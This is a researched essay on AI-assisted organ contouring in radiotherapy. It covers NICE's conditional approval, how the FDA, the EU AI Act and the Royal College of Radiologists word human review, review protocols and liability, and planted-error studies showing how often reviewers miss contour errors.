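AI contouring won't necessarily help patients start treatment sooner. *A multi-centre real-world evaluation of AI-assisted organ at risk contouring* (Inverarity, Caswell-Midwinter and colleagues, 2026) compared 399 AI-contoured cases with 227 manual ones from eight NHS departments. Contouring took a median of three days by hand and zero days with AI, meaning it finished the day it started. But review took three days with AI and one day without, and both groups finished review a median of seven days after the planning scan. The AI group started treatment 17 days after the scan and the manual group 15 days after, a difference that was not statistically significant.

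The departments had booked their review sessions at regular intervals, so a contour that was ready early waited for the next session. Most departments hadn't formally revised their pathways after buying the software. Inverarity, Baeza and colleagues interviewed 32 staff in five departments for *Evaluating the Impact of Implementing AI-Assisted Contouring on Radiotherapy Staff and Workflows*, and all of them still reported saving time. Some used the time for training or service development, and others said it helped with work-life balance.

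These results are compatible, because an oncologist can save half an hour without any patient starting treatment a day earlier. But the comparison between pathways is fairly weak. No department adopted AI during the study, so Inverarity and colleagues couldn't compare a department before and after adoption. Instead, they used older manual cases and two departments without AI as the comparison. They also recorded dates rather than minutes, so they couldn't show how long the corrections took.

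Oncologists reviewed every manual case but were the first reviewers in only 38% of AI cases. Dosimetrists, radiographers and others first reviewed the rest. This relieves oncologists, who are scarce, but it also means the AI pathway changed both the contour and the person checking it.

Larger trials have begun to measure more than contouring time. HospiMedica's *AI Tool Automates Radiotherapy Planning for Cervical and Prostate Cancer* describes ARCHERY, which enrolled more than 1,000 patients in India, South Africa, Jordan and Malaysia to test a tool that both contours and plans treatment. In results presented in 2026, the tool's plans reached a high standard in more than 95% of cervical cancer cases and 85% of prostate cancer cases. Those percentages don't show how many manual plans would have reached the same standard, or how the patients fared. LOCATOR, a phase II randomised trial listed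 on the trial-tracking site Syfrah, aims to enrol 444 participants with breast cancer to compare AI-assisted with fully manual contouring on contour quality and oncologists' time.

### NICE's conditional adoption

In September 2023 NICE allowed the NHS to use nine AI contouring tools while their companies gathered more evidence. The tools seemed useful, but there was little evidence on dose and none on patients' long-term outcomes. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to aid contouring for radiotherapy treatment planning* (HTE11, 2023) lists them as AI-Rad Companion Organs RT, ART-Plan, DLCExpert, INTContour, Limbus Contour, MIM Contour ProtégéAI, MRCAT Prostate plus Auto-contouring, MVision Segmentation Service and RayStation. AutoContour and OSAIRIS, a tool built by a Cambridge hospital trust, had to wait because they lacked a CE or UKCA mark.

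NICE required professional review of every contour. It also required the companies to arrange studies, report to NICE every year and submit their evidence within three years, after which NICE would decide on routine use. If the companies did not meet these conditions, NICE could withdraw the guidance.

Whether the software would save money depended on its price, which ranged from £4 to £50 per plan. With a radiographer at £65 an hour doing the contouring, a hospital would need to save about 4 minutes per patient to recover the lowest price and 47 minutes to recover the highest. NICE's clinical experts expected savings of 10 to 30 minutes, worth about £11 to £33 at that rate. Those savings would easily cover the lowest price, but they would cover the highest only if the software saved the time of better-paid staff.

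NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence technologies to aid contouring* (2023) divides the missing evidence into evidence the committee must have and evidence that would be helpful but is not required. The King's College London evaluation was the only named study already under way with several of the products. It became Inverarity and colleagues' paper, which supplied some of the missing evidence.

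| Evidence | Status in the plan | What the King's evaluation provided |
|---|---|---|
| Total contouring time, including review and edits, for each structure | Essential | Dates for each step, but no minutes and no breakdown by structure |
| Staff grades and costs | Essential | Reviewers' professions, but no costs |
| Acceptability of the contours | Essential | Ratings of 396 sets: 80% needed no edits or minor ones, and 3.5% needed major ones |
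| Dose and adverse effects | Helpful | Neither |
| Other treatment sites and patient groups | Helpful | Breast and lung, but no separate results for unusual anatomy |

The ranking of dose evidence is hard to defend. HTE11 itself lists the effect on radiation dose among its "key outcomes", and only four of the 11 products that NICE assessed had any dosimetric evidence. The plan lists no relevant evidence on adverse effects of treatment for any of the nine approved tools. For MRCAT Prostate, it lists no relevant evidence under any of the plan's four headings and no study in progress.

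Mirada, which made DLCExpert, then left the market. In February 2025 NHS England cancelled the central funding for contouring software after the 51 trusts that offer radiotherapy had begun work on installing it, according to The Guardian's *‘Ridiculous’ cuts to AI cancer tech funding in England could cost lives*. Many departments faced returning to manual contouring, which would also have made it harder to collect evidence from routine use of the software.

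The three years ended in late September 2026, but there is no readily findable announcement of what the companies submitted or what NICE decided. In May 2026 the original guidance still stood under a new number, HTG695, and NICE's *Awaiting development* page listed the topic among evaluations not yet started. NICE has continued to use the conditional route. Pharmaphorum's *Five AI tools to spot prostate cancer backed for NHS use* reports that in October 2026 NICE backed temporary use of five tools that help find prostate cancer on MRI.

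Lovell, Barnish and colleagues (2025), who belong to the group that assessed contouring tools for NICE, anticipated this weakness in *NICE's early value assessment*. They note that such agreements have no agreed quality standards for the evidence and no clear consequences for collecting it badly, apart from a greater risk of rejection. They also point out that withdrawing a technology can cost money. A hospital that has reorganised its staff around the software may therefore be reluctant to give it up, even if the evidence turns out to be weak.

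### Whether to require outcome trials

Contour scores, dose and time are substitutes for the outcomes patients care about, which are cancer recurrence and side effects. A randomised trial would test these outcomes directly, along with the changes in staffing and habits that come with the software. NICE's committee thought the risk from reviewed contours was likely to be low, partly because neither the studies nor its experts had reported any adverse events. The absence of reports is weak evidence, because radiation damage can take years to appear and is very difficult to trace to a contour.

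Outcome trials are difficult because they would have to be large. If 10% of patients have a serious late side effect after manual contouring, a trial would need about 3,800 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 12%. It would also need years of follow-up, during which the software would change. Radformation went from version 3 of AutoContour to version 5 in less than three years. Hospitals might no longer be able to buy the tested tool by the time the results were published.

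For organs at risk, dose evidence is a reasonable substitute. Researchers know much about how dose to the rectum or spinal cord relates to injury, so if a tool's contours lead to the same doses as experts' contours, a large difference in side effects is unlikely. This holds only if the tool defines the organ in the same way as the research behind the dose limit, and if the test counts each case in which a dose limit is exceeded as well as comparing average doses. Such evidence, together with timed studies that include correction, should be enough for a tool whose output a qualified person reviews.

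The argument is much weaker for target volumes, where the reference contour may be wrong. If a tool consistently draws smaller targets than oncologists do, a dosimetric test will show that part of the reference target is underdosed, but not whether that part contained any cancer. Only data on recurrences and side effects can settle that, so a tool that changes the usual target size should be tested in an outcome trial. The same applies to any proposal to use contours without review, since the existing evidence mostly concerns contours that someone has corrected.

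Such a trial could have hospitals adopt the software in a random order and compare results through routine records, without special appointments to follow every patient. NICE estimated that changing the national radiotherapy dataset to collect the missing evidence could take up to two years, which would only just have fitted into the three-year period. For organs at risk, the more urgent problem is that NICE's plan would let a company's software be adopted routinely without any dose evidence.

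## Specifying the human review

Risk classes, pass marks and dose studies all assume that a qualified person reviews the contours before anyone uses them. A hospital that writes only "a human checks the output" in its procedures hasn't specified who that person is, what they look at, how long they have or what they may do about a bad contour. That wording permits both a trained radiographer scrolling through every organ in time set aside for the job and an oncologist clicking "approve all" between clinics.

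### How the rules word it

In the United States, the requirement for human review is part of the indications for use. According to the FDA file for Varian's AI Contouring, clinics must combine the product with other software "to review, edit, and accept contours". That sentence doesn't mention a profession, slices, time or records. A second sentence reserves the output for "qualified and trained medical professionals". The predicate device's indications included "trained" but not "qualified". Either description could cover both a dosimetrist and an oncologist.

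On usability, the FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 calls for manufacturers to describe the intended users, their qualifications and training, and how much of the existing workflow the device automates. The FDA calls a task critical if doing it wrongly, or not at all, could cause serious harm, and it wants manufacturers to test such tasks with users. Reviewing a contour seems to be a critical task. Varian carried out human factors testing, but its public summary gives no results. AI Contouring leaves image viewing to the planning software, so testing the contouring product alone would miss most of the review.

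In the European Union, Manis (2026), in *Dispositivi medici che utilizzano l'intelligenza artificiale*, describes the MDR as resting exclusively on the purpose that the manufacturer declares. A review requirement under the MDR therefore appears mainly in that declaration and in the instructions for use. The AI Act adds direct duties. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the manufacturer has to enable the people who oversee a high-risk system to do the following, "as appropriate and proportionate":

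- understand its capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- stop it safely.

Stopping matters little for ordinary contouring, because the software finishes long before treatment begins. The freedom to disregard the output matters much more.

Manufacturers can build safeguards into the product, such as blocking the export of any contour that nobody has opened, or specify measures for the hospital to take, such as stating in the manual that users must check everything. Either might satisfy Article 14, and the statement in the manual costs far less. The article's one precise rule requires two people to separately confirm a result, but it covers remote biometric identification, not medical devices.

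The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the hospital's duties. The people it assigns to oversight need competence, training, authority and support, but the hospital remains free to organise its own staff. If the hospital has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the manufacturer or distributor, and also the authorities.

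In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier describe the division of responsibility for automation bias between manufacturers and users as asymmetric. The manufacturer has to make it possible for reviewers to be aware of the bias, which a paragraph in a manual could arguably do, while the hospital has to find people who can resist it. Neither article expressly requires anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch. Both could also lose much of their effect on devices if legislators adopt the exemptions the TÜV-Verband has warned about.

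The Royal College of Radiologists is by far the most specific about human review. It asks for a structured check of each contour, protected time in the reviewer's job plan, and a named professional who is accountable for the result.

| | US indications for AI Contouring | US draft guidance | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | UK professional guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Defines the cleared use | Recommendation to manufacturers | Law, applying to devices from August 2028 | Advice from peers |
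| Reviewer | "Qualified and trained medical professionals" | Manufacturer describes users and training | People with competence, training, authority and support | Trained professional whom local rules entitle to approve contours |
| Task | Review, edit and accept | Manufacturer tests whether users can work safely | Interpret, override or stop | Check every structure, on every slice, in three planes |
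| Timing | Not specified | Manufacturer describes the workflow | While the system is in use | Ideally before planning |
| Record | Not specified | No rule for individual reviews | Automatic logs, for at least six months | Checklists, plus the original contours in an archive |

None of these texts would work as a hospital procedure on its own, so the hospital has to write one. The UK guidance contains the most material to start from.

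### Who may review

Under the UK's ionising radiation rules, IR(ME)R, a hospital can entitle a radiographer, a dosimetrist or a physicist to approve contours, provided that the person has adequate training and the employer keeps a record of it. The rules divide responsibilities among an employer, a referrer, a practitioner and operators. The practitioner, usually a clinical oncologist in radiotherapy, justifies the exposure and has to ensure that each patient's treatment is individually planned. Operators, who need not be doctors, carry out the practical parts, including contouring. The employer's written procedures set out who may act in each role and for which tasks.

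Entitlement can be limited to certain structures. For prostate treatment, a dosimetrist might approve the bladder and femoral head contours but pass lymph node targets to an oncologist. An operator has to be a person, so the hospital can't delegate approval to the software. The Royal College of Radiologists states that auto-contouring doesn't change the IR(ME)R roles.

The college is less clear about who carries the final responsibility. The introduction to its guidance gives it to whichever professional approves the contours, who may be a delegated radiographer or dosimetrist. In the chapter on daily use, clinical staff approve the contours "with the clinical oncologist taking ultimate responsibility". The journal version, *Royal College of Radiologists Guidance Statements on the Use of Auto-contouring* (Mackay, Banfill, Bernstein and others, 2026), gives overall responsibility to the approver.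 A hospital should specify who is responsible in its own procedures, especially if someone other than an oncologist reviews first, as in most of the AI cases in the King's evaluation.

Training has to cover anatomy, contouring and reviewing. The college treats the last two as separate skills and wants reviewers to have both. Reviewers need experience of contouring by hand to know, for example, where the upper end of the rectum is difficult to place, but with only that experience they will look for the errors people make rather than those software makes. The college suggests keeping a local collection of faulty auto-contours for new reviewers to study, and having experienced staff contour some cases by hand to stay in practice.

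The procedure should give the dosimetrist the authority to send a case back without asking permission, even if planning is due to start within an hour. This requirement is easy to overlook. The procedure should also state when the dosimetrist must call an oncologist, for example if a tumour has displaced an organ or the target itself looks wrong.

### When to review, and on which images

Reviewers should check the segmentation before planning starts. A correction made afterwards can require a new plan, which gives the reviewer a reason to decide that the error is small enough to leave.

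The college asks reviewers to check each structure on every slice in the axial, sagittal and coronal planes, which cut the body crosswise, from front to back and from side to side. Each plane can reveal errors that another hides. For example, a contour that stops two slices early can look correct on every axial slice it covers, but the sagittal view shows its blunt end. Following the instruction literally is demanding. A rectum 12 centimetres long and 4 centimetres across appears on 40 axial slices at 3-millimetre spacing, plus about 40 sagittal and 40 coronal images at 1 millimetre. At one second per image, checking that organ alone takes about two minutes.

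Display settings can also cause errors in the review. A CT viewer shows only part of the range of densities, called the window, at a time. With the wrong window, a reviewer can mistake gas in the bowel for the fat around it and leave out part of the bowel, so the college recommends preset windows. A reviewer who has used an MRI scan to see the prostate better should still do the final check on the planning CT, because a misalignment between the scans would shift the contour.

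The software could also show where it is uncertain, which the college lists among ways to reduce automation bias. The FDA draft warns, however, that poorly designed explanations and visualisations can significantly mislead users. If a display colours the high-confidence parts of a contour green, reviewers may stop looking at them, even though those parts can be wrong. A manufacturer should therefore test such a display with reviewers before offering it as a safeguard.

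For a measurement tool, the reviewer needs to see the outline used to calculate the result, because a cardiologist cannot check the outline from the number alone. For example, the software might include one slice too many at the base of the left ventricle when the heart is emptiest. If the cavity is 4 centimetres across and the slice is 8 millimetres thick, this adds 10 millilitres to the measured volume, which can be enough to lower the ejection fraction from 60% to 53%.

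### Editing, rejecting and recording

For each structure, the reviewer must at least be able to accept the software's contour, edit it or redraw it from scratch. The Royal College of Radiologists would require an edit only if it affects the treatment plan, and warns against retouching contours just to make them look hand-drawn. When a contour needs extensive changes, redrawing may be quicker. Before redrawing, the reviewer should hide the software's version, because people tend to stay close to a line they have already seen. The college calls this anchoring bias.

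A fourth option is to reject the whole set and contour the patient by hand. The college wants a fully manual pathway to be always available, in case the software fails or a clinical trial protocol doesn't permit auto-contours.

For each patient, the department should keep:

- the product, model version and template that produced the contours
- the software's contours before anyone edited them
- the decision on each structure, with a reason for any rejection
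- the reviewer's name and role, and the date and time of approval.

The first two items are easy to lose. Most manufacturers write the software version into the header of the output file, but another system may drop it when resaving the file. The college's solution is to archive the original file.

The college also suggests renaming structures as an additional safeguard, which takes little effort. The software could deliver a structure called "Rectum_auto", and the planning template could accept only "Rectum", so that somebody has to act on each contour before planning begins. However, a new name or a ticked box shows only that somebody clicked. Comparing the structure's volume before and after review adds some information. If one reviewer changes nothing in 50 consecutive patients while colleagues regularly correct the rectum, the department should find out why.

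### A protocol for a prostate case

Take a man whose prostate and seminal vesicles are the target, on a planning CT scan. The hospital has entitled a radiographer to approve the organs at risk, and the oncologist approves the target. Their review could run like this:

1. The radiographer checks that the tool suits the patient. If he has a metal hip, or gel that the department's scope of use excludes, a colleague contours him by hand.
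2. The radiographer looks over the whole set in the sagittal and coronal views before editing anything. This should reveal missing organs, swapped labels and skipped slices. A script counts the separate pieces in each structure and flags strays.
3. The two reviewers go through the structures in the order of the table below, each taking their own.
4. They check how the structures fit together. The rectum must not overlap the prostate, and the sigmoid colon should begin where the rectum ends.
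5. They check any structure that the software derived from another. AI Contouring can add margins and crop contours automatically, and a margin built around the original prostate contour may not follow a later correction.
6. They rename and approve the structures, and planning begins.
7. Once the plan exists, the oncologist views the dose over the scan itself, and checks which tissue lies in the high-dose region whatever its label.

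| Order | Structure | Mean Dice | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prostate and seminal vesicles | 0.87 and 0.77 | Top and bottom of the prostate; how much of the vesicles the protocol includes |
| 2 | Rectum | 0.82 | The wall facing the prostate, on every slice; gas inside the outline |
| 3 | Bladder | 0.95 | The base beside the prostate first, then the top |
| 4 | Sigmoid colon and small bowel | 0.80 and 0.89 | Any loop lying near the target |
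| 5 | Penile bulb | 0.74 | Position below the prostate; a small shift matters in so small an organ |
| 6 | Femoral heads | 0.95 | Left and right labels; where the outline stops on the bone |

The Dice figures come from Varian's summary on the FDA website, which lists them for syngo.via RT Image Suite, whose algorithms AI Contouring reuses. Ranking the structures by Dice score would give a different order. The penile bulb has the lowest score but comes fifth, and the bladder ties for the highest but comes third because part of it touches the target. The order also depends on the treatment. If the oncologist adds the pelvic lymph nodes to the target, the bowel moves up to second or third place, since loops of it can lie against the nodes.

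The order protects the most important structures if the reviewer tires or runs out of time. It doesn't excuse stopping after the third.

### Review with the patient on the table

In online adaptive radiotherapy, the team makes a new plan during the treatment session, while the patient lies on the treatment table. The machine takes a new scan, software contours the anatomy on it, and a reviewer corrects the contours. The planning system then recalculates the beams, and the team checks the plan and treats the patient. The patient has to keep still throughout, so the reviewer has only minutes to make corrections.

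A longer review can also make the contours less accurate. If the bladder fills at 3 millilitres a minute, it will be 30 millilitres larger after a ten-minute review than it was on the scan, and it may have pushed the prostate or bowel out of place.

The Royal College of Radiologists wants departments to follow the same recommendations online as for the original plan, but acknowledges that time is limited. There will rarely be time to check every structure on every slice in three planes. The FDA draft lists urgent use among the conditions that make an AI device's output harder for users to interpret, so the shortest reviews may also be the most error-prone.

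A department can do much of the work before the first session, when the oncologist approves a full set of contours and decides which of them staff must correct each day. For the prostate, these might be the target and any parts of the rectum, bladder and bowel within 2 or 3 centimetres of it. The femoral heads hardly change shape, so the software can copy them from the approved set and the reviewer only has to confirm that they line up with the bone. The procedure should also set a time limit and a fallback. If the reviewer can't approve the contours in time, the team either delivers the original plan, provided it is still safe for that day's anatomy, or takes the patient off the table.

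The effect of a missed error depends on the number of treatment sessions. An error in one session affects 5% of the treatment in a 20-session course but 20% in a five-session course. If the software repeats the error in every session and the reviewers keep accepting it, spreading the dose over more sessions gives no protection.

Daily review will also nearly always have to be delegated, because few departments can spare an oncologist for every session. The reviewer is likely to be a radiographer at the machine, who needs the authority to abandon the adapted plan even while colleagues and the next patient are waiting. The tool also needs separate checking. The college warns that a model for this purpose must have been trained on scans from the treatment machine, because the original planning scans can look different.

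### Whether some structures can go unreviewed

PV-iCurve Pro contours more than 200 structures. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them all would take 100 minutes, longer than drawing by hand the dozen or so that most plans need. Reviewers asked to do this will skim, and may skim the rectum as quickly as the ribs. Leaving some structures unreviewed can therefore improve safety as well as save time, because reviewers can give more attention to the contours where errors are dangerous. Part of this argument comes from the Royal College of Radiologists, which expects reviewers who concentrate on steep dose gradients to be more likely to find the failures that harm patients.

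The best reply is the college's own point that only clinician review can pick up one-off failures. A femoral head model that averages 0.95 can still outline the wrong bone in one patient. Reviewers can't use the dose gradient to determine in advance which contours are harmless, because the planning software calculates where to send the dose partly from those contours. If the femoral head outline is 5 centimetres too high, the software protects the wrong piece of bone and may send a beam through the real femoral head, while the dose displayed for the "femoral head" looks excellent.

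The reply is convincing for any structure that influences the plan, but that doesn't mean they all need the same review. For the femoral heads, a script that checks volume, position and left-right symmetry, followed by a look at one coronal view, would catch an outline on the wrong bone in seconds. The check of dose against the scan itself, in step 7 of the protocol, provides a second chance to catch the error because it doesn't rely on the labels. If a structure influences neither the plan nor any other decision, the department should remove it from the template, because an unreviewed contour left in the file may look approved to whoever opens it next.

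NICE's conditions and the college currently require review of every contour before use. An American clinic that skipped this review would be departing from the indications for AI Contouring.

### Who is liable when review fails

The Royal College of Radiologists calls the approver "ultimately responsible", by which it means professionally accountable. The courts decide who compensates an injured patient, and because they have issued few judgments about AI contours, lawyers have to reason from general rules.

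In the UK, an NHS patient would normally sue the trust, which is liable for its employees' negligence. The court would ask whether the reviewer met the standard of a responsible body of fellow professionals, and the college's guidance would probably be part of the evidence. A reviewer who never opened the sagittal view and missed a gap in the rectum contour would be hard to defend. If the trust had allowed three minutes for a review that needed fifteen, the patient could argue that the trust itself was at fault for running an unsafe system.

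The manufacturer may also be liable. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product. The patient has to show a defect, damage and a causal link, but not negligence. A third party's omission doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the patient, so the manufacturer couldn't avoid liability by arguing that the reviewer should have caught the error. It could still seek a contribution from the hospital where national law allows.

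If the company sells the tool as a source of drafts for correction, it has a better argument at an earlier stage, which is that a wrong draft is not in itself a defect. That argument is reasonable for an occasional, obvious error, but much weaker for a plausible, repeated error that the company knew about and didn't disclose.

The US Supreme Court held in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that 510(k) clearance doesn't generally block patients' claims under state law. Manufacturers usually meet their duty to warn by warning the clinician rather than the patient. Varian's advice that patients under 50 may need more careful review could therefore help the company in court, and count against a clinic that gave a 40-year-old's contours only its usual quick review.

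All of these arguments depend on knowing how the error entered the contour. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short to establish this, because radiation injuries can appear years after treatment. If the hospital has kept only the approved contour, nobody can tell whether the software made the error and the reviewer missed it, or the reviewer introduced it while editing.

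## Testing whether reviewers catch errors

Human review makes an imperfect contouring tool safe only if reviewers catch nearly all of its serious errors. Suppose a tool fails on 2% of structures, each patient has 30 structures, and reviewers catch 90% of the failures. About 6% of patients then go on to treatment planning with at least one uncaught error. If f is the failure rate, c the catch rate and n the number of structures per patient, the formula is

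share of patients with an uncaught error = 1 − (1 − f × (1 − c))^n

| Failures that reviewers catch | Patients with at least one uncaught error | Uncaught errors per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 600 |
| 50% | 26% | 300 |
| 70% | 17% | 180 |
| 80% | 11% | 120 |
| 90% | 6% | 60 |
| 95% | 3% | 30 |
| 99% | 0.6% | 6 |

The formula treats every failure and every miss as independent, which is doubtful. Failures cluster in unusual patients. *Gross failure rates and failure modes for a commercial AI‐based auto‐segmentation algorithm* (Temple and Rowbottom, 2024) compared a tool's contours of four organs with manual ones in 500 head and neck patients. The tool failed badly 24 times, and in 22 of those the patient had unusual anatomy, dental work that disturbed the image or an unusual position on the scanner. Misses probably cluster too, since a reviewer in a hurry may skim all 30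 structures. If the average catch rate stays the same, clustering doesn't change the total number of uncaught errors, but it concentrates them in fewer patients.

A more serious problem is that a blurred boundary can mislead both the software and the reviewer. Suppose four in five failures are obvious, and reviewers catch 98% of those but only 58% of the subtle ones, for an overall catch rate of 90%. If a new version of the tool eliminates every obvious failure, its failure rate drops from 2% to 0.4%, but the catch rate also drops to 58%, so uncaught errors fall by only about a sixth. A catch rate measured on one version therefore may not apply to the next.

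### Why plausible contours are hard to check

Reviewers can let a visible error through for several reasons. A radiographer with automation bias sees that the contour leaves out part of the rectal wall but assumes the software is right. If she is anchored, she trusts her own judgement but starts from the software's line, so she moves a boundary by 3 millimetres when it is 5 millimetres out. The Royal College of Radiologists also describes review fatigue, in which users grow so familiar with a tool that they don't report a systematic error as it becomes more common.

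A tired or inexperienced person may draw contours with jagged edges or a jump between slices, and reviewers learn to look for these flaws. Software can draw a smooth contour around the wrong area. The college's list of typical errors includes leaving out the bowel wall next to a pocket of gas, adding a distant organ of similar density, and contouring only part of the spinal cord. Neatness is a much better sign of accuracy in a person's work than in the software's, because a colleague who can draw a neat spinal cord normally knows where it should end.

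To measure how many errors reviewers miss, researchers have to know where the errors are, which usually means planting them. Asking clinicians whether contours look acceptable doesn't provide this measurement. A systematic review in the abstract book of ESTRO (2026), the European radiotherapy society, found 132 papers in which clinicians rated auto-contours, using 126 different scales. In 73 of them, the researchers did not explicitly say whether they had hidden the source of the contours from the raters.

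### Experiments with planted errors

The most direct test comes from a group at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas that develops the Radiation Planning Assistant, a tool for automated contouring and planning. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, Nealon, Douglas and colleagues (2023) told four physicists that the test was about the system's usability, without mentioning that it might contain errors. The first physicist reviewed ten sets of contours. In one, the researchers had deleted ten slices from the target for a cervical cancer treatment, and in another they had removed one side of the target on every slice. The physicist caught one of the two errors.

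The researchers then found a software bug that hid edits from the reviewer. They fixed it and restarted with the other three physicists, who each reviewed five sets in which the only error was missing slices. All three missed it. With so small a sample, the result is compatible with a true catch rate of up to 63%, but it is still alarming because anyone scrolling through the slices could have seen the gap.

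The task's design probably explains much of the failure. The physicists had to upload files, match structure names and read a long PDF instead of using their planning system. Several said that contouring wasn't part of their job and that they weren't comfortable questioning the physicians' judgement. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how an oncologist would perform with familiar software, but it shows how a formal approval step can fail to catch errors. In another part of the study, a radiation therapist pointed out every planted error in a set of CT scans, then got distracted and approved all the scans anyway.

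A high catch rate can also be misleading, because a reviewer who flags nearly everything will catch every error even if they can't tell good plans from bad. In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, five physicists from the same centre reviewed 20 automated prostate plans, four of which had the wrong safety margin around the target. Two physicists never commented on margins. The other three caught all four errors, but they also flagged between 37% and 87% of the correct cases. Margins are hard to measure by eye, so these figures may not apply to misplaced organ contours.

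In *Development and validation of a checklist for use with automatically generated radiotherapy*, Nealon, Court and colleagues (2022) planted errors in treatment plans, such as treatment of the wrong side of the body. Without a checklist, eight physicists caught 27 of 40 errors and eight trainee physicists caught 21 of 40. When the target did not cover the region in the prescription, half of the physicists noticed but none of the trainees did. Experience may explain the difference, but the trainees also reported spending less time on each plan. In the margin experiment, experience ranged from three months to ten years and made no visible difference to who caught the errors.

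All three experiments tested physicists, most of them on finished plans. None tested the people who usually review organ contours, working in their own software with a normal amount of time.

### Edited contours against independent ones

Researchers can also have clinicians edit the tool's real output, then compare the edited contours with those the same clinicians drew without the tool. *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues, 2025) reports such a comparison with two oncologists and 25 patients. The table gives each oncologist's mean Dice coefficient against reference contours drawn by a panel of three experts.

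| Structure | Software alone | Edited by the oncologists | Drawn by the oncologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate target | 0.74 | 0.81 and 0.80 | 0.85 and 0.83 |
| Rectum | 0.75 | 0.81 and 0.86 | 0.84 and 0.86 |
| Bladder | 0.93 | 0.94 and 0.94 | 0.93 and 0.91 |
| Left femoral head | 0.93 | 0.95 and 0.93 | 0.93 and 0.94 |

Both oncologists improved the software's prostate contours by editing them, but drew better ones from scratch. However, in a subset of 15 patients, their agreement with each other on the prostate rose from 0.78 when they drew by hand to 0.89 when they edited the software's contours. A hospital that measured only consistency would have concluded that the tool had improved the target contours.

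Arjmandi and colleagues suggest automation bias as one explanation, but they also say the oncologists may have seen the remaining differences and judged them too small to matter. When the researchers made a new plan for each set of contours, every plan met the dose limits. However, they appear to have scored each plan on the contours used to make it, so the scores can't show the effect of tissue those contours left out. The study also covers only one hospital and one product. If its two oncologists also sat on the reference panel, the reference would favour their manual contours.

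*Clinical validation of an automatic atlas‐based segmentation tool for male pelvis CT* found no detectable harm from editing in a blinded comparison, but it used older atlas-based software. Such software needs heavier corrections, which may have kept the oncologists alert.

Records from routine use suggest that final contours move towards the software's. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Real‐world clinical impact of implementing and updating a deep learning‐based automatic contouring*, studied rectal cancer patients at a hospital in Beijing. They ran the software on 50 earlier patients whose contours oncologists had drawn by hand. For organs, the mean Dice coefficient between the software's contours and the oncologists' was 0.80. In 50 patients treated after the hospital adopted the software, the coefficient between its drafts and the final contours was 0.88. For targets, the change from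 0.87 to 0.88 was not statistically significant. Wang and colleagues think the software may have guided the oncologists, but this part of the study had no separate reference, so it can't show whether any such guidance improved the contours.

Individual habits differ as well. *Detecting Automation Bias in AI Autocontouring* (Doolan, Karousiou and colleagues) tracked how four radiographers edited contours in more than 400 patients. The radiographers edited 13 of 14 structures less than clinicians had during commissioning. After the researchers presented these findings, one radiographer began to edit the brain contour far more. Less editing could mean that staff had stopped looking carefully, or that they had learned which corrections don't matter.

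### What other reading tasks add

These contouring studies provide little evidence on how experience and time pressure affect reviewers, but experiments on other kinds of image reading offer some clues. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

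*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on 20 brain scans. With false AI findings on the screen, inexperienced readers called 23% of the readings unremarkable, down from 63% without them. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable in both cases.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, and their estimates were further from the truth under time pressure. But they were no more likely to abandon a correct judgement about whether the share was above 25% because of wrong AI advice. Such reversals occurred in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The 560 include cases in which the advice was correct, so the rate was higher when the advice was wrong.

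These results make it plausible that inexperienced contour reviewers are at greater risk of missing errors, but the percentages don't apply to contouring. A radiologist choosing a category makes a single judgement, whereas a contour reviewer can compare a line with visible anatomy on many slices. In the mammography study, the suggestion was wrong for 12 of the last 40 images. Contouring tools fail badly far less often, so their reviewers may trust them more and have less practice at spotting failures.

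### Risk analyses and incident reports

The MD Anderson team took its planted errors from an earlier failure mode and effects analysis. In this method, a group lists possible failures, scores each from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the scores to rank the risks. The team published its results in 2022 as *Using Failure Mode and Effects Analysis to Evaluate Risk*. The conference version, *Curbing the Errors From Automated Tools Based On An FMEA* (2021), reports that 126 of the 290 possible failures were specific to the automated process. Automation bias, operator error and software error caused the ten highest-ranked failures. The team changed the interface and the training to address 21 failures that scored above 125, and the highest score fell from 486 to 288. The lower score reflects the team's revised opinion, because it had not counted errors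 before and after the changes.

An earlier study, *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment* (2019), ranked a physician's failure to review the plan comprehensively as the fourth-greatest risk. *Multicentre prospective risk analysis of a fully automated* (2025) rates the points where people interact with the automated process as riskier than the technology, and warns that staff may lose the skill to judge its output. *Re-evaluation of the prospective risk analysis*, also a later study, reports that after a year of online adaptive radiotherapy, the clinic's top-ranked risk was a stand-in physician who knew the machine but not the details of the patient's contours.

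Such analyses can help a hospital decide what to test, but they don't measure how often reviewers catch errors. The MD Anderson team had rated missing slices only 5 out of 10 for difficulty of detection, but three physicists in a row then failed to notice them. The team had also given missing slices an overall score of 120, just below its threshold for action, although the three scores printed beside it multiply to 60.

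Incident reports also can't show what share of errors reviewers catch. An error that a reviewer misses may never enter a database such as the UK Health Security Agency's unless a later check or an injury reveals it.

### The reply that people draw bad contours too

It would be unfair to expect a tool and its reviewer to be perfect, because manual contours also contain errors. Temple and Rowbottom examined 44 cases in which the software's contour differed greatly from the manual one, and blamed the manual contour in 20 of them. Across the 2,000 contours, the failure rate was 1.0% for people and 1.2% for the software. The manual contours came from clinical records, so they had presumably passed the hospital's checks, while nobody had reviewed the software's.

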